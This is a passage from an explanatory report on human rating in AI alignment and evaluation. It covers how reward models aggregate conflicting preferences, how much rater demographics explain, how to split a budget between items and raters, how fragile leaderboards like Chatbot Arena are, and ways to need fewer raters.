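Even a perfect sample doesn't solve the problem of fitting one reward to people who want different things. Suppose 60% of people firmly prefer the secular answer to the grieving user and 40% firmly prefer the one that draws on faith. A reward model fitted to one vote per person scores the secular answer 0.41 points higher, as it would for any 60/40 split. With one anonymous label per pair, the data can't distinguish this population from one in which everyone thinks the secular answer is better but clicks on the wrong one 40% of the time.

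Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model never receives, such as who the rater is. Reinforcement learning then increases the majority answer's lead, as it does for answers that agree with the user. With β at 0.1, a language model that initially gave the two answers equally often gives the secular one 98% of the time after training, so the 40% of raters who prefer the other answer almost never get it.

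How the developer combines the judgements determines which group wins and by how much. In the table, the secular group scores the secular answer 6 out of 10 and the other answer 5, while the religious group scores them 3 and 8. The last row assumes that 60 secular raters label 50 pairs each and 40 religious raters label 200 each.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| One vote per person | secular answer leads by 0.41 in reward |
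| Majority votes of five people | secular answer leads by 0.77 |
| Majority vote of the whole population | secular answer wins every pair |
| Average score | faith-based answer wins, 6.2 to 4.8 |
| All labels counted equally | faith-based answer leads by 0.98 |

Majority voting hides the minority's preferences more completely as the panel grows. Averaging scores takes account of how much people care, so a minority with strong feelings can outweigh a nearly indifferent majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe an imaginary college adviser chatbot. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on choices alone would teach the chatbot to mention the grant less, which would be slightly more convenient for most users but a serious loss for those who need the money. However, a rater can gain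 influence over an average by exaggerating, giving 10 to one answer and 0 to the other.

When the developer pools all the labels, the result depends on who labeled the most. In the last row, the minority provides 8,000 of the 11,000 labels, so the result matches its preference. The developer can prevent this by giving each person equal total weight.

With more than two possible answers, the majority's favourite can lose even when everyone has equal weight. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly from all the answers, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks each answer by its Borda count, the share of people who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. For example, the grieving user could receive a secular answer, one that mentions faith gently, or a sermon. The 60% rank them in that order, while the 40% like the gentle answer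 best, then the sermon, then the secular one. The gentle answer then ranks first, with an average of 70% against 60% for the secular one.

- The secular answer beats each of the others with 60% of the vote, for a count of 0.6.
- The gentle answer gets 40% against the secular one and 100% against the sermon, for a count of 0.7.
- The sermon gets 40% and 0%, for a count of 0.2.

The reward model therefore ranks the gentle answer first, although 60% of people prefer the secular one. If the developer had left out the sermon, the secular answer would have ranked first. The gentle answer may well be the better compromise, since it is everyone's first or second choice, but the developer did not choose it for that reason.

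Some methods for handling unreliable raters treat disagreement as error, which makes matters worse for a minority. Liu, Shi and Sun describe models that multiply the difference in reward by a reliability score for each rater. If a religious rater keeps choosing the less popular, faith-based answer, the best-fitting score for that rater may be negative. The model then counts each of those votes as evidence for the secular answer.

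Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, compared ways of combining ratings. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five chatbot answers for toxicity and other qualities, with about three raters per answer, and fine-tuned seven models on the toxicity ratings. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their scale, compared with 0.229 for average ratings, 0.158 for majority votes and 0.146 for one rating per answer. Training only on answers where all raters agreed reduced it by 0.039.

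Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Their best evidence is the comparison between averages and majority votes, because both give one label per answer. Training on every rating, by contrast, used about three times as many labels, and requiring full agreement probably left only a small fraction of the answers. GPT-4o-mini, another AI model, scored toxicity by a single standard, so the test can't show whether the groups who disagreed about toxicity were equally satisfied with the result.

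### How much background explains

Several datasets show that raters' demographic backgrounds affect their judgments but explain only a small part of their disagreement. Recruiting a few people from each group may therefore miss many of the differences in values.

For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) recruited American raters from different age groups and ethnic backgrounds. Each rated the safety of the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something harmful. After careless raters were removed, each conversation had 104 ratings. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) analysed these ratings together with those of another 990 conversations. It found that ethnicity alone made no clear difference for most groups, but that it did in combination with gender. South Asian women were more likely than White raters to find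 a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely.

Some of these estimates rest on very few people, such as the ten Indigenous raters. The analysis suggests that Indigenous raters without a college education were about three times as likely as White raters to call a conversation unsafe, but the plausible range runs from 0.8 to 16 times. A pool large enough to represent a whole population can still be far too small to represent its subgroups. The researchers recommend giving each rater fewer items and hiring more raters when money is short, as the formula for the pool's error also implies.

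Ali and colleagues found that men rated the same answers 18% less toxic than women did, and that Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from a regression on ranked categories, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the scale. People within each group also disagreed a lot, with alpha for toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44 for women, men, liberals, conservatives, White participants and Black participants.

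In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the disagreement raters' backgrounds explained in DICES and two other datasets. No single characteristic, such as age or gender, accounted for more than 6.2% of the variation in ratings of the same text, and in DICES none accounted for more than 1.7%. Agreement rates for pairs of raters from the same group and pairs from different groups differed by at most about three percentage points.

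Small percentages like these can still reflect sizeable differences between groups. If a characteristic divides raters into two equal halves and opinion overall is evenly split, the share of variance it explains is the square of the gap between the halves. A share of 6.2% corresponds to a gap of 25 percentage points, for example 62.5% against 37.5%, and 1.7% to a gap of 13 points. A 25-point gap matters when a developer sets a policy for millions of users, but it is little help in predicting what any one person will prefer.

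Nationality is a poor guide to an individual's preferences. Zhang and colleagues commissioned a survey in which 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose between answers written to reflect different values, such as traditional or secular ones. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts in English. The models nearly always gave secular answers that emphasised self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

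This uniformity limits what even a large and varied pool of raters can teach a model. Raters can't express a preference for a traditional answer if all four options are secular. On average, only 15% of four-answer sets generated in the usual way included a traditional answer. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four answers representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Models fine-tuned on choices between the more varied answers moved towards the intended values in about 70% to 90% of comparisons, instead of staying near chance. An AI judge made those choices, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from the answers, not how human raters would have chosen.

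### Models of groups and individuals

A developer can try to predict what each group or person prefers instead of fitting one reward to everybody. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained language models on five sets of ratings of qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. Some models received each rater's age, gender, race and education, and others received only an identification number. When the models predicted how known raters would rate new texts, demographics helped slightly and identification numbers helped much more, because they let the model learn each rater's habits. Neither helped with raters the model had never seen. Demographics had helped mainly with raters who had an unusual combination of characteristics, which worked like an identification number.

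Wang and colleagues found that demographics are more useful for predicting averages than individual ratings. Their trained models estimated the share of raters who would find a text offensive, and when the models also reasoned about each rater's background, the mean squared error fell from 0.120 to 0.075. Accuracy for individual raters fell slightly, from 58.3% to 56.5%. Part of the improvement in averages may come simply from more varied predictions. A model without information about the raters tends to give them all the same yes-or-no prediction, so its averages tend towards 0% or 100%. When raters are divided, any variation in the predictions would bring the average closer to the actual split.

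Modeling individual raters requires repeated labels from each person. The datasets in *Beyond Demographics* have between 41 and 350 labels per rater. The median is 19 comparisons per person in PRISM and 67 in Community Alignment. The number needed depends on how strongly people differ, and only pairs that bear on that difference help. If cautious people choose the cautious answer 80% of the time and others choose it 20% of the time, five pairs that involve caution are enough to classify a rater correctly 94% of the time. If the rates are 55% and 45%, even 21 such pairs give the right answer only 68% of the time.

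Developers can reduce the number of labels by assuming that people's tastes have common ingredients. The method in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a small set of reward functions from everyone's choices and describes each person by a set of weights:

reward for person n = w_n1 × V_1 + w_n2 × V_2 + … + w_nK × V_K

Because each person's weights add up to one, a developer with K = 5 reward functions needs to estimate only four numbers for a new person instead of a whole reward model. This works only if the original pool of raters was varied enough to reveal the reward functions needed to describe new people. If nobody in the pool was religious, no set of weights will describe a religious user well.

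Other methods don't need to know who gave each label. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes a small collection of reward functions whose disagreements match those in the population. If the population split 60/40 in favour of the secular answer, three of five functions would favour it and two would favour the other answer. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) learn the main directions of preference from anonymous feedback, though they tested their method on simulated control tasks rather than language models. Siththaranjan and colleagues have the reward model predict a range of possible scores for each answer. In Anthropic's data, which combine labels for helpfulness with labels for harmlessness, this method identified answers on which the two goals conflict.

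A developer who knows what each group wants still has to decide how the model should answer. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) lists methods that adapt to groups, methods that adapt to individuals, and methods such as MaxMin-RLHF that prioritise the group a model serves worst. In the example with scores, the worse-off group scores the secular answer 3 and the faith-based answer 5, so prioritising that group would mean choosing the faith-based answer. Personalisation would give each user the answer they prefer, which suits questions about grief and religion but not questions of fact, where it could confirm whatever the user already believes.

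### A small panel with a written policy

On questions of safety, a developer may prefer to write down what the model should do and train a few people to apply the rules, rather than have the model reflect everyone's preferences. Those people then judge whether a response follows the policy, a question that usually has a right answer even when the question behind the policy does not. The annotators for BeaverTails agreed much more often once they had learned the researchers' criteria. If Jafari and colleagues had told the psychiatrists that a response without an explicit reminder could score at most 2 for boundaries, one careful reader could have checked each response.

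Jafari and colleagues object that settling such disagreements would require one expert to give up a clinical philosophy, and that long discussion may produce conformity instead of independent judgement. But a psychiatrist can apply a hospital's rule without agreeing with it. People can also criticise a written policy in a way they can't criticise the average of thousands of private judgements, and a policy can protect a minority. For example, a rule that college advice must cover financial aid would keep the Pell Grant in the chatbot's answers, whatever most users preferred.

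A panel of this kind can reach different verdicts from the public. A safety expert at Google also labelled each of the 350 DICES conversations (though not the other 990), and five other experts then checked the label. The experts' label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations, including 30% that the experts called unsafe and the crowd called safe. Each conversation had 104 raters, so chance explains little of this gap. The crowd may have missed real harms, or the experts may have applied stricter rules than most people want. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that separating sincere differences of belief from rater error needs more work. Either way, another hundred untrained raters would not have reproduced the experts' labels.

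Somebody still has to choose the policy. Ali and colleagues warn that small groups of developers often define the principles and may leave out other people's views. Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging ratings is also a policy about whose judgement counts, even if nobody chose it deliberately. They also point out that patients, carers and community health workers might want different rules from psychiatrists.

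Choosing a rule and applying it require different numbers of people. Three trained raters may be enough to check whether answers contain a reminder. To find out what share of users want one, a developer could ask 1,000 randomly chosen users that one question, which would give a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points. The developer would still have to decide how much weight to give a minority with more at stake, such as people in a crisis who have no one else to ask.

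## How many raters it takes to say which model is better

Developers also collect human judgements to find out which of two models is better. Suppose a team can pay for 1,000 judgements. It could ask one person about each of 1,000 items, or ten people about each of 100. With N items and K raters per item, the budget is N × K judgements, and the team wants to choose N and K so that repeating the study with new items and raters would probably give the same winner.

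For a simple win rate, one rater per item is usually best, as long as many different people do the rating. Studies often need more than ten raters per item when they measure how well a model reproduces the whole range of human opinion.

### A simulated contest with a known winner

With real models, nobody knows for certain which is better, so nobody can check whether a study picked the right one. In 2023 Wein and colleagues got round this with a simulator that makes one model worse on purpose. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, used it to compare ways of dividing a budget. The models in these simulations do the same job as the raters, such as judging how toxic a comment is, and the better model is the one whose judgements are closer to people's. The simulation works as follows:

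1. Draw the human ratings. Each item gets an average rating and a spread, and the simulator draws K ratings around that average.
2. Draw K ratings per item for model A from the same distributions, so that A behaves like another group of people.
3. Draw K ratings per item for model B, but shift B's averages by a small amount, so that B is slightly worse.
4. Apply a metric, such as the distance between a model's average rating and the human average, and record how far A beats B.
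5. Mix A's and B's ratings at random and apply the metric again. Any gap that remains is due to chance. Over thousands of repetitions, these gaps form the null distribution.
6. Calculate the p-value, which is the share of chance gaps that are larger than the gaps between the unmixed models. A p-value below 0.05 counts as significant.

Because A really is better, the p-value should approach zero as the budget grows, and dividing the budget well makes it fall faster. Homan and colleagues fitted the simulator to seven real datasets. They found that five to ten ratings per item were too few for many common metrics, and that as many as 100 could be worthwhile even if this meant fewer items. When the metric was the average distance from the human ratings, a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 judgements.

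In these simulations, K is also the number of times each model responds to an item, so part of the benefit of a larger K comes from measuring the models more precisely. Collecting more responses costs much less than hiring more raters, so a real team could ask a model for 100 responses and still hire only ten raters.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) extended the method to categorical ratings in *Forest vs Tree* and found that a much smaller budget was enough. On every dataset, at least one metric could tell A from B with 1,000 judgements or fewer, and the smallest sufficient budget almost always had more than ten raters per item. Two members of the team report in *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) that the study tested budgets from 100 to 50,000 judgements, with one to 500 raters per item. They conclude that the usual one to five raters are often too few, and that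 even a larger budget can give unreliable results if it is badly divided between items and raters.

The figure of 1,000 is a best case because it assumes the most favourable metric and the best division for each dataset, which a team may not know in advance. It also depends on how much worse the simulator makes model B. In general, detecting a gap half as large takes about four times as many judgements. A significant p-value in the simulation doesn't guarantee that a repeat study will detect the difference. If the chance gaps and the real gaps both follow bell curves of the same width, a budget that just reaches a p-value of 0.05 will miss the difference in about one study out of four.

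### Majority votes and the range of opinion

The best number of raters depends on the metric, because some metrics give the wrong answer when there are few raters. Suppose 70% of people would call a certain kind of comment toxic. Model A calls such comments toxic in 70% of its responses, exactly matching the split in human opinion. Model C always calls them toxic.

With one human rating and one model response per comment, model A disagrees with the human 42% of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7), and model C disagrees 30% of the time. C looks better even though A is closer to human opinion, and collecting more comments only makes this wrong verdict more certain. Correcting it requires more ratings and responses per comment. With ten of each, A's share of "toxic" responses differs from the human share by about 16 percentage points on average, and C's differs by 30. With a hundred of each, the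 differences are 5 and 30 points.

If the team only wants to know how often a model matches the majority, C is the better model, because the majority calls these comments toxic. Extra raters then only help identify the majority answer more reliably. One rater gives the majority answer 70% of the time, five raters 84% and eleven raters 92%. Having eleven raters label one comment costs as much as having one rater label eleven comments, and Korn and Welty advise that adding items generally helps more than adding raters for this kind of accuracy.

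Homan and colleagues found something similar for a metric that counts the items on which A is closer than B to the human average. If A's error on an item is 0.10 and B's is 0.12, A wins that item, and it still wins if a new group of raters changes its error to 0.11. Extra raters make the errors more precise but often don't change which model wins an item, so this metric benefits more from extra items. A metric that averages the errors changes with every small shift in them, so it benefits more from extra raters.

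### Raters who judge many items

Homan and colleagues treated all ratings as independent, which they acknowledge is unrealistic because most raters judge many items. Ignoring the dependence between ratings from the same rater makes results look more certain than they are.

Suppose model A wins 280 of 500 comparisons against model B, a win rate of 56%. If the 500 judgements are independent, the standard error is √(0.56 × 0.44 / 500), or 2.2 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 51.6% to 60.4%. The whole interval is above 50%, so A seems to be better.

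Suppose five raters made 100 comparisons each, and chose A 72, 63, 54, 50 and 41 times. One of them prefers B, another has no preference, and A owes most of its lead to the two who like it best. Five other people might well have preferred B overall. An analyst can allow for this by treating the five win rates as the data. Their average is 56% and their standard deviation is 11.9 points, so the standard error of the average is 11.9 / √5, or 5.3 points. Five win rates give only a rough estimate of how much raters vary, so the 95% interval extends 2.78 standard errors each way instead of the usual 1.96. It runs from 41% to 71%, which includes 50%, so the team can't say which model is better.

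The formula for raters who share errors also works for judgements that share a rater. If each rater makes m judgements, and ρ is the correlation between two judgements by the same rater, the equivalent number of independent judgements is the total divided by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

This divisor is called the design effect, for which *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) cites a 1965 work by the statistician Leslie Kish. The table applies it to the same 56% win rate with a modest correlation of ρ = 0.05, which means that raters' underlying win rates for model A have a standard deviation of 11 points.

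| Raters | Comparisons each | Equivalent independent comparisons | Interval ignoring raters | Interval clustered by rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 84 | 51.6–60.4% | 41.0–71.0% |
| 50 | 10 | 345 | 51.6–60.4% | 50.6–61.4% |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 51.6–60.4% | 51.6–60.4% |

With 50 raters, the interval is only slightly wider and A is still the winner. The five raters could not show which model is better even with unlimited comparisons, because the interval would still extend about 14 points on either side of the win rate. A small pool causes the same sampling error when a developer measures people's values.

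Ignoring which rater made each judgement also produces false winners. If the population as a whole has no preference between the two models, the analysis should wrongly declare a winner in only 5% of studies. An analysis that treats the judgements as independent does so in about 42% of studies with five raters and about 10% with 50.

In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) added this problem to the simulations. They drew items and raters at random from real datasets instead of inventing ratings. To make model B worse, they randomly altered 30% of its responses in one version and 20% in another. They then compared two ways of drawing raters. The first picked new raters for every item, as if nobody judged more than one, and the second tracked each rater across items. For the DICES safety ratings, in which all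 raters judged every conversation, the second method drew K people once and used their ratings for every item. For the Stanford toxicity data, in which the same people rated a batch of 20 comments, it drew whole batches.

The table gives the smallest budget that produced a significant result, with the number of raters per item in brackets. "Accuracy" compares majority votes, and "distance" compares the full distribution of ratings.

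| Dataset and metric | Responses altered | New raters for every item | Raters followed across items |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES, accuracy | 30% | 5,000 (40) | 5,000 (40) |
| DICES, accuracy | 20% | 25,000 (20) | more than 50,000 |
| DICES, distance | 30% | 1,000 (40) | 1,000 (100) |
| DICES, distance | 20% | 1,000 (80) | 2,500 (100) |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 30% | 500 (1) | 2,500 (1) |
| Toxicity, accuracy | 20% | 1,000 (1) | 5,000 (1) |
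| Toxicity, distance | 30% | 500 (9) | 1,000 (20) |
| Toxicity, distance | 20% | 1,000 (8) | 2,500 (10) |

For accuracy on DICES with 30% of responses altered, following the raters left the required budget at 5,000 but raised the p-value from 0.019 to 0.045, so the result was only just significant. With 20% altered, even the largest budget tested was too small. Both cases involve sizable differences between models. In the 30% case, A's accuracy was about 15 points higher than B's.

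For accuracy on the toxicity data, the budget rose fivefold. A design effect of 5 with batches of 20 implies that ρ is about 0.2. This estimate is rough. Pandita and colleagues tried only a few budgets (250, 500, 1,000, 2,500 and so on), so the true increase could be anywhere between twofold and tenfold.

Pandita and colleagues recommend that people who build test sets consider using more raters per item. Their results support this for metrics that use the full distribution of ratings, and for accuracy on DICES. But for accuracy on the toxicity data, one rater per comment was best whether or not the simulation kept track of individual raters. This may be because only about five people had rated each comment, so a sample of 20 raters included the same few people repeatedly. When the researchers kept only five of the DICES raters, the results began to resemble those for toxicity. The advice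 to favour items over raters for majority-vote accuracy may therefore hold partly because most datasets have so few raters per item.

### One rating on more documents

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) recommends collecting a single rating per item. Professional translators marked errors in the output of 15 English–German and 13 English–Chinese translation systems, with three translators rating each of 181 documents. Riley and colleagues simulated smaller studies by drawing subsets of these ratings, and measured how often every significant difference between systems in one study pointed the same way in a second. For the same number of ratings, studies that rated n documents once were consistently more likely to replicate than studies that rated n/2 documents twice.

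The mathematics of averages explains why. Suppose a study estimates how far A is ahead of B on average, and J different people do the rating. The variance of that estimate is roughly

V_items / N + V_raters / J + V_rest / (N × K)

V_items is how much A's lead truly varies from item to item, and V_raters is how much it varies from rater to rater. V_rest covers everything else, including careless mistakes. With a fixed budget, N × K doesn't change, so V_rest adds the same amount however the team divides the money. Raising K reduces N, which makes the V_items term larger. The V_raters term depends only on how many different people take part.

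Suppose a team can collect 500 comparisons, V_items is 0.05, V_rest is 0.20, and there are enough raters that V_raters hardly matters. With one rater on each of 500 items, the standard error of the win rate is 2.2 points. With five raters on each of 100 items it is 3.0 points, and with 25 raters on each of 20 items it is 5.4 points. As with training labels, extra votes on the same item are a poor use of the budget unless new items are expensive.

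Riley and colleagues' data vary a good deal between documents. Two translators who ranked the systems on a single document agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 for English–German and 0.29 for English–Chinese. When the ranking used all the documents both had rated, the correlation rose to 0.69 and 0.85. Much of the disagreement averaged out over documents without extra ratings per document.

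Other studies of average preference support the same conclusion. *Dynamic Human Evaluation for Relative Model Comparisons* (2021) found that giving each item to one random worker identified the better model with the least labelling. Li and colleagues cite Dorner and Hardt's proof that, under certain assumptions about choices between two options, a large enough budget is better spent on new items than on relabelling old ones.

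Most of the conflict with Homan and colleagues comes from a difference in metrics. A metric that compares the distribution of opinion on each item requires measuring each item precisely, while the average score used to compare translation systems does not.

The rest probably comes from how the simulations make model B worse. They alter 30% of B's responses at random, which harms it on all kinds of items, so B is never better at anything. Real models have different strengths, and one may write better poems while the other writes better code. Because the simulations include little variation of that kind, they can reach significance on DICES with 100 raters and only ten conversations. A team comparing two real chatbots on ten conversations would learn a lot about those conversations but very little about how the chatbots compare on others. The simulations therefore probably overstate the value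 of extra raters compared with extra items.

Riley and colleagues' study has limits too. Their raters were trained professionals, and the data contained at most three ratings per item. All the simulated studies drew on the same six or seven translators for each language pair, so they show how stable a ranking is within one team of raters, not whether a newly hired team would agree. Dividing the work equally among raters gave more stable rankings for English–German, but concentrating it among fewer raters did so for English–Chinese, where translators agreed closely on the overall order of the systems. Riley and colleagues still recommend equal shares, which is sensible when nobody knows beforehand how closely raters will agree.

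Their largest improvement came at no extra cost, from having the same translator rate every system's version of a document. For English–German, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning versions to translators freely. It stops a harsh translator from lowering one system's scores more than another's.

*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) recommends testing all models on the same items for a similar reason. If two models' scores on the same item have a correlation of 0.8, the variance of the difference between them is a fifth of what it would be with separate items, so the team needs a fifth as many items.

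### Leaderboards that a few votes can change

Chatbot Arena, now called LMArena, is a public website where users type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. A Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into a ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. On one release of the data, removing two of 57,477 votes made two versions of GPT-4 swap places.

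| Data | Who judged | Votes or games | Removals that changed first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | website users | 57,477 | 2 |
| Chatbot Arena | AI model | 49,938 | 9 |
| NBA basketball | – | 109,892 | 17 |
| Webdev Arena | website users | 10,501 | 18 |
| Vision Arena | website users | 29,845 | 28 |
| MT-bench | AI model | 2,400 | 40 |
| Search Arena | website users | 24,469 | 61 |
| MT-bench | experts | 3,355 | 92 |

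In both decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, a user preferred an answer from a model ranked below 40th to one from a version of GPT-4. Such upsets affect a Bradley-Terry ranking more than ordinary losses do, because the formula gives them a very low probability.

The result is less serious than it sounds, because a lead that two votes can reverse is effectively a tie. The data cover 64 models, so an average model took part in about 1,800 comparisons. If it won half of them, its number of wins would vary by about 21 through chance alone. A confidence interval would have shown the tie without any search for influential votes. Basketball rankings are similarly fragile, although nobody doubts who won each game. However, Huang and colleagues found that rankings based on confidence intervals could also change, and that a sole leader could lose that status after a small number of votes were removed.

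Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, also reversed votes and found that three reversals were enough to change the leader in the Chatbot Arena data. Making one model overtake another so clearly that their confidence intervals no longer overlapped took 13 times as many changes on average. Changing up to 30 votes at random barely affected the order. A leaderboard is therefore much more vulnerable to someone who chooses which votes to change than to a few careless users. Widespread carelessness does matter, though. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which replacing 10% of votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

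MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully written questions, produced the most robust of the AI rankings. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because experts judged the answers and the questions separated the models well. The questions may matter more than the experts, since the version with an AI judge was also more robust than any of the public arenas. MT-bench also compares only six models, and GPT-4's lead over the runner-up, Claude-v1, was probably wider than the gap between the top two in a list of 64 models.

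Removing votes doesn't show how the result might change with different questions. All 3,355 expert votes on MT-bench concern the same 80 questions, and another 80 might favour a different model. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) examined this kind of uncertainty in leaderboards with AI judges. Rerunning a judge never changed the top model, but two to seven of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small to distinguish from chance. The main cause was the choice of prompts. A perfectly consistent judge would have left nearly as many gaps in doubt, and more raters on the same prompts would not have helped much either.

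### Leaderboards with different voters

A ranking can also depend on who votes. For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 models in conversations of at least three turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

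On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places. Some of this must be chance, because many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate. But chance should also affect ranks in ethnic and political groups, and the average shift there was only 1.3 places for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups, so age probably makes a difference. All three researchers work for Prolific, a company that supplies raters and would benefit if developers recruited more representative samples.

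Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, divided LMArena votes into four groups by the language of the prompt. They used a voting method that selects either one model or a mixture of models that no rival can beat on average. With all votes pooled, it selected Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. When they instead scored each choice by the language group that liked it least, the best choice was a mixture of Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. Millions more votes from the same mix of users would make the pooled result more certain, but would not make Gemini the best choice for every group.

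Safety rankings may depend even more on who judges. Experts and the crowd often disagreed about the DICES conversations, so a model that looks safer to one group may not look safer to the other. Ordinary users may also see little difference in safety between models. In Petrova and colleagues' study, participants rated the two models equal on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons, but equal overall in only 10%. At those rates, 500 comparisons would produce about 450 overall preferences but only 175 on safety, and a team would need about 1,290 comparisons to get 450 preferences on safety.

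## Ways to need fewer raters

Few teams can afford ten or more raters for every item. They can often manage with fewer if they first measure how much their raters differ, collect extra votes only where they could change the verdict, or make each judgement more accurate. AI judges can also take over part of the work. Most of these methods don't change who the raters are, so they reduce random error more than they correct for mistakes or tastes the raters share.

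### A pilot study

Before spending the main budget, a developer can estimate how much raters differ by having 10 to 20 people judge the same small set of items. A smaller group gives a poor estimate. With three people, the standard error of the estimated variance between raters is about as large as the variance itself. It falls to 43% of the variance with 12 people and 32% with 20.

Suppose 12 people each score the same 50 answers from 1 to 10. The developer can then separate the sources of variation:

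- From each score, subtract the answer's average and the amount by which that rater usually scores above or below the others. What remains is taste and occasion noise, with a variance of 1.8.
- The answers' average scores have a variance of 1.05. Taste and noise contribute 1.8 / 12 = 0.15 of this, which leaves 0.90 for real differences between answers.
- The raters' average scores have a variance of 0.336. Taste and noise contribute 1.8 / 50 = 0.036, which leaves 0.30 for severity.

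If the same people will score every answer in the main study, rater severity doesn't affect the ranking, and single-rater reliability is 0.90 / (0.90 + 1.8), or 0.33. By the Spearman-Brown formula, eight raters give a panel reliability of 0.8. If each answer goes to a different group of people, severity counts as error too. Single-rater reliability falls to 0.30, and the panel needs ten raters to reach 0.8.

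The pilot can also show whether to have people score answers twice. Suppose the raters rescore some answers two weeks later, and the squared differences from their first scores average 1.2. The variance from occasion noise is half that, 0.6, which leaves 1.2 for differences in taste. Seven people scoring everything twice would reach a reliability of 0.8, but that takes 14 judgements per answer instead of eight.

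Eight is an estimate. With 50 answers, the 95% interval for the reliability of 0.33 runs from about 0.24 to 0.45, so the panel might need from 5 to 13 people. Real data can vary this much. In *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026), two three-person panels each judged 75 different pairs of customer-service conversations conducted by an AI agent, choosing the better conversation in each pair. Alpha was 0.45 in one panel and 0.24 in the other, which would have led to panels of 5 and 13. A developer could reasonably start with eight raters and recalculate after the first few hundred answers.

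If the pilot items differ more from one another in quality than the items in the main study do, the pilot will overstate reliability and the panel will be too small. A pilot also can't detect mistakes that all the raters share.

### More votes only where raters disagree

Many pairs don't need a full panel. A developer can ask two raters and bring in a third only when they disagree. The result is always the same as a majority vote of three, because a third vote can't overturn two that match. If raters agree 73% of the time, this takes an average of 2.27 votes per pair instead of 3. Similarly, a majority vote of five can stop as soon as one answer has three votes. If each rater is right 84% of the time, that takes 3.5 votes on average.

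A bolder rule is to keep asking raters until one answer leads by two votes. If each rater is right 65% of the time, this gives the right answer on 78% of pairs with an average of 3.7 votes, while a majority of five is right on 76%. But if opinion is evenly divided, one answer will still eventually lead by two, after four votes on average, and the developer will record a preference that doesn't exist. Limiting the number of votes, and labelling pairs that reach the limit "no clear preference", makes this less likely.

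Stopping early also biases the vote shares. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A. The first two raters will agree on 58% of such pairs, which will then look unanimous, whereas only 37% would be unanimous if three people always voted. Agreement calculated from all the collected votes is therefore too high. The developer can avoid this by calculating agreement from only the first two votes on each pair.

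The bias is more serious when a team compares two models and stops as soon as the difference is statistically significant. If the models are equally good and the team checks at five evenly spaced points, it will declare a false winner in about 14% of studies instead of 5%.

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a test set of AI agents' attempts at tasks on computers and phones, using senior reviewers only when annotators disagreed. Three annotators independently judged whether each of 1,128 attempts had succeeded and wrote down their reasons. All three agreed on 75%. Two senior reviewers examined each of the other 282 together and decided by discussion instead of counting votes, so an annotator who was alone in noticing a failure could still prevail. This took about 3,950 readings, 30% fewer than if five people had read every attempt.

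The weakness of this design is that nobody routinely checks unanimous verdicts. If the annotators' errors were independent, 75% unanimity would mean that each was right about 91% of the time and all three were wrong on only about one attempt in the whole set. But when senior reviewers re-examined 373 candidates for a harder version of the test, they found 18 wrong labels, each of which had come from either three unanimous annotators or an earlier senior review. Sending a random tenth of the unanimous attempts to the senior reviewers would have added only about 85 cases and shown how often unanimous annotators were wrong.

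Sun and colleagues also discarded 109 attempts, citing quality problems. If these were harder to judge than the rest, discarding them makes both people and AI judges look more reliable than they are. The reported "calibrated" alpha of 0.797 is also higher than ordinary alpha could be, because pairs of annotators agreed 83.3% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and ordinary alpha can't exceed 0.67 at that rate.

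### Weighting raters by estimated reliability

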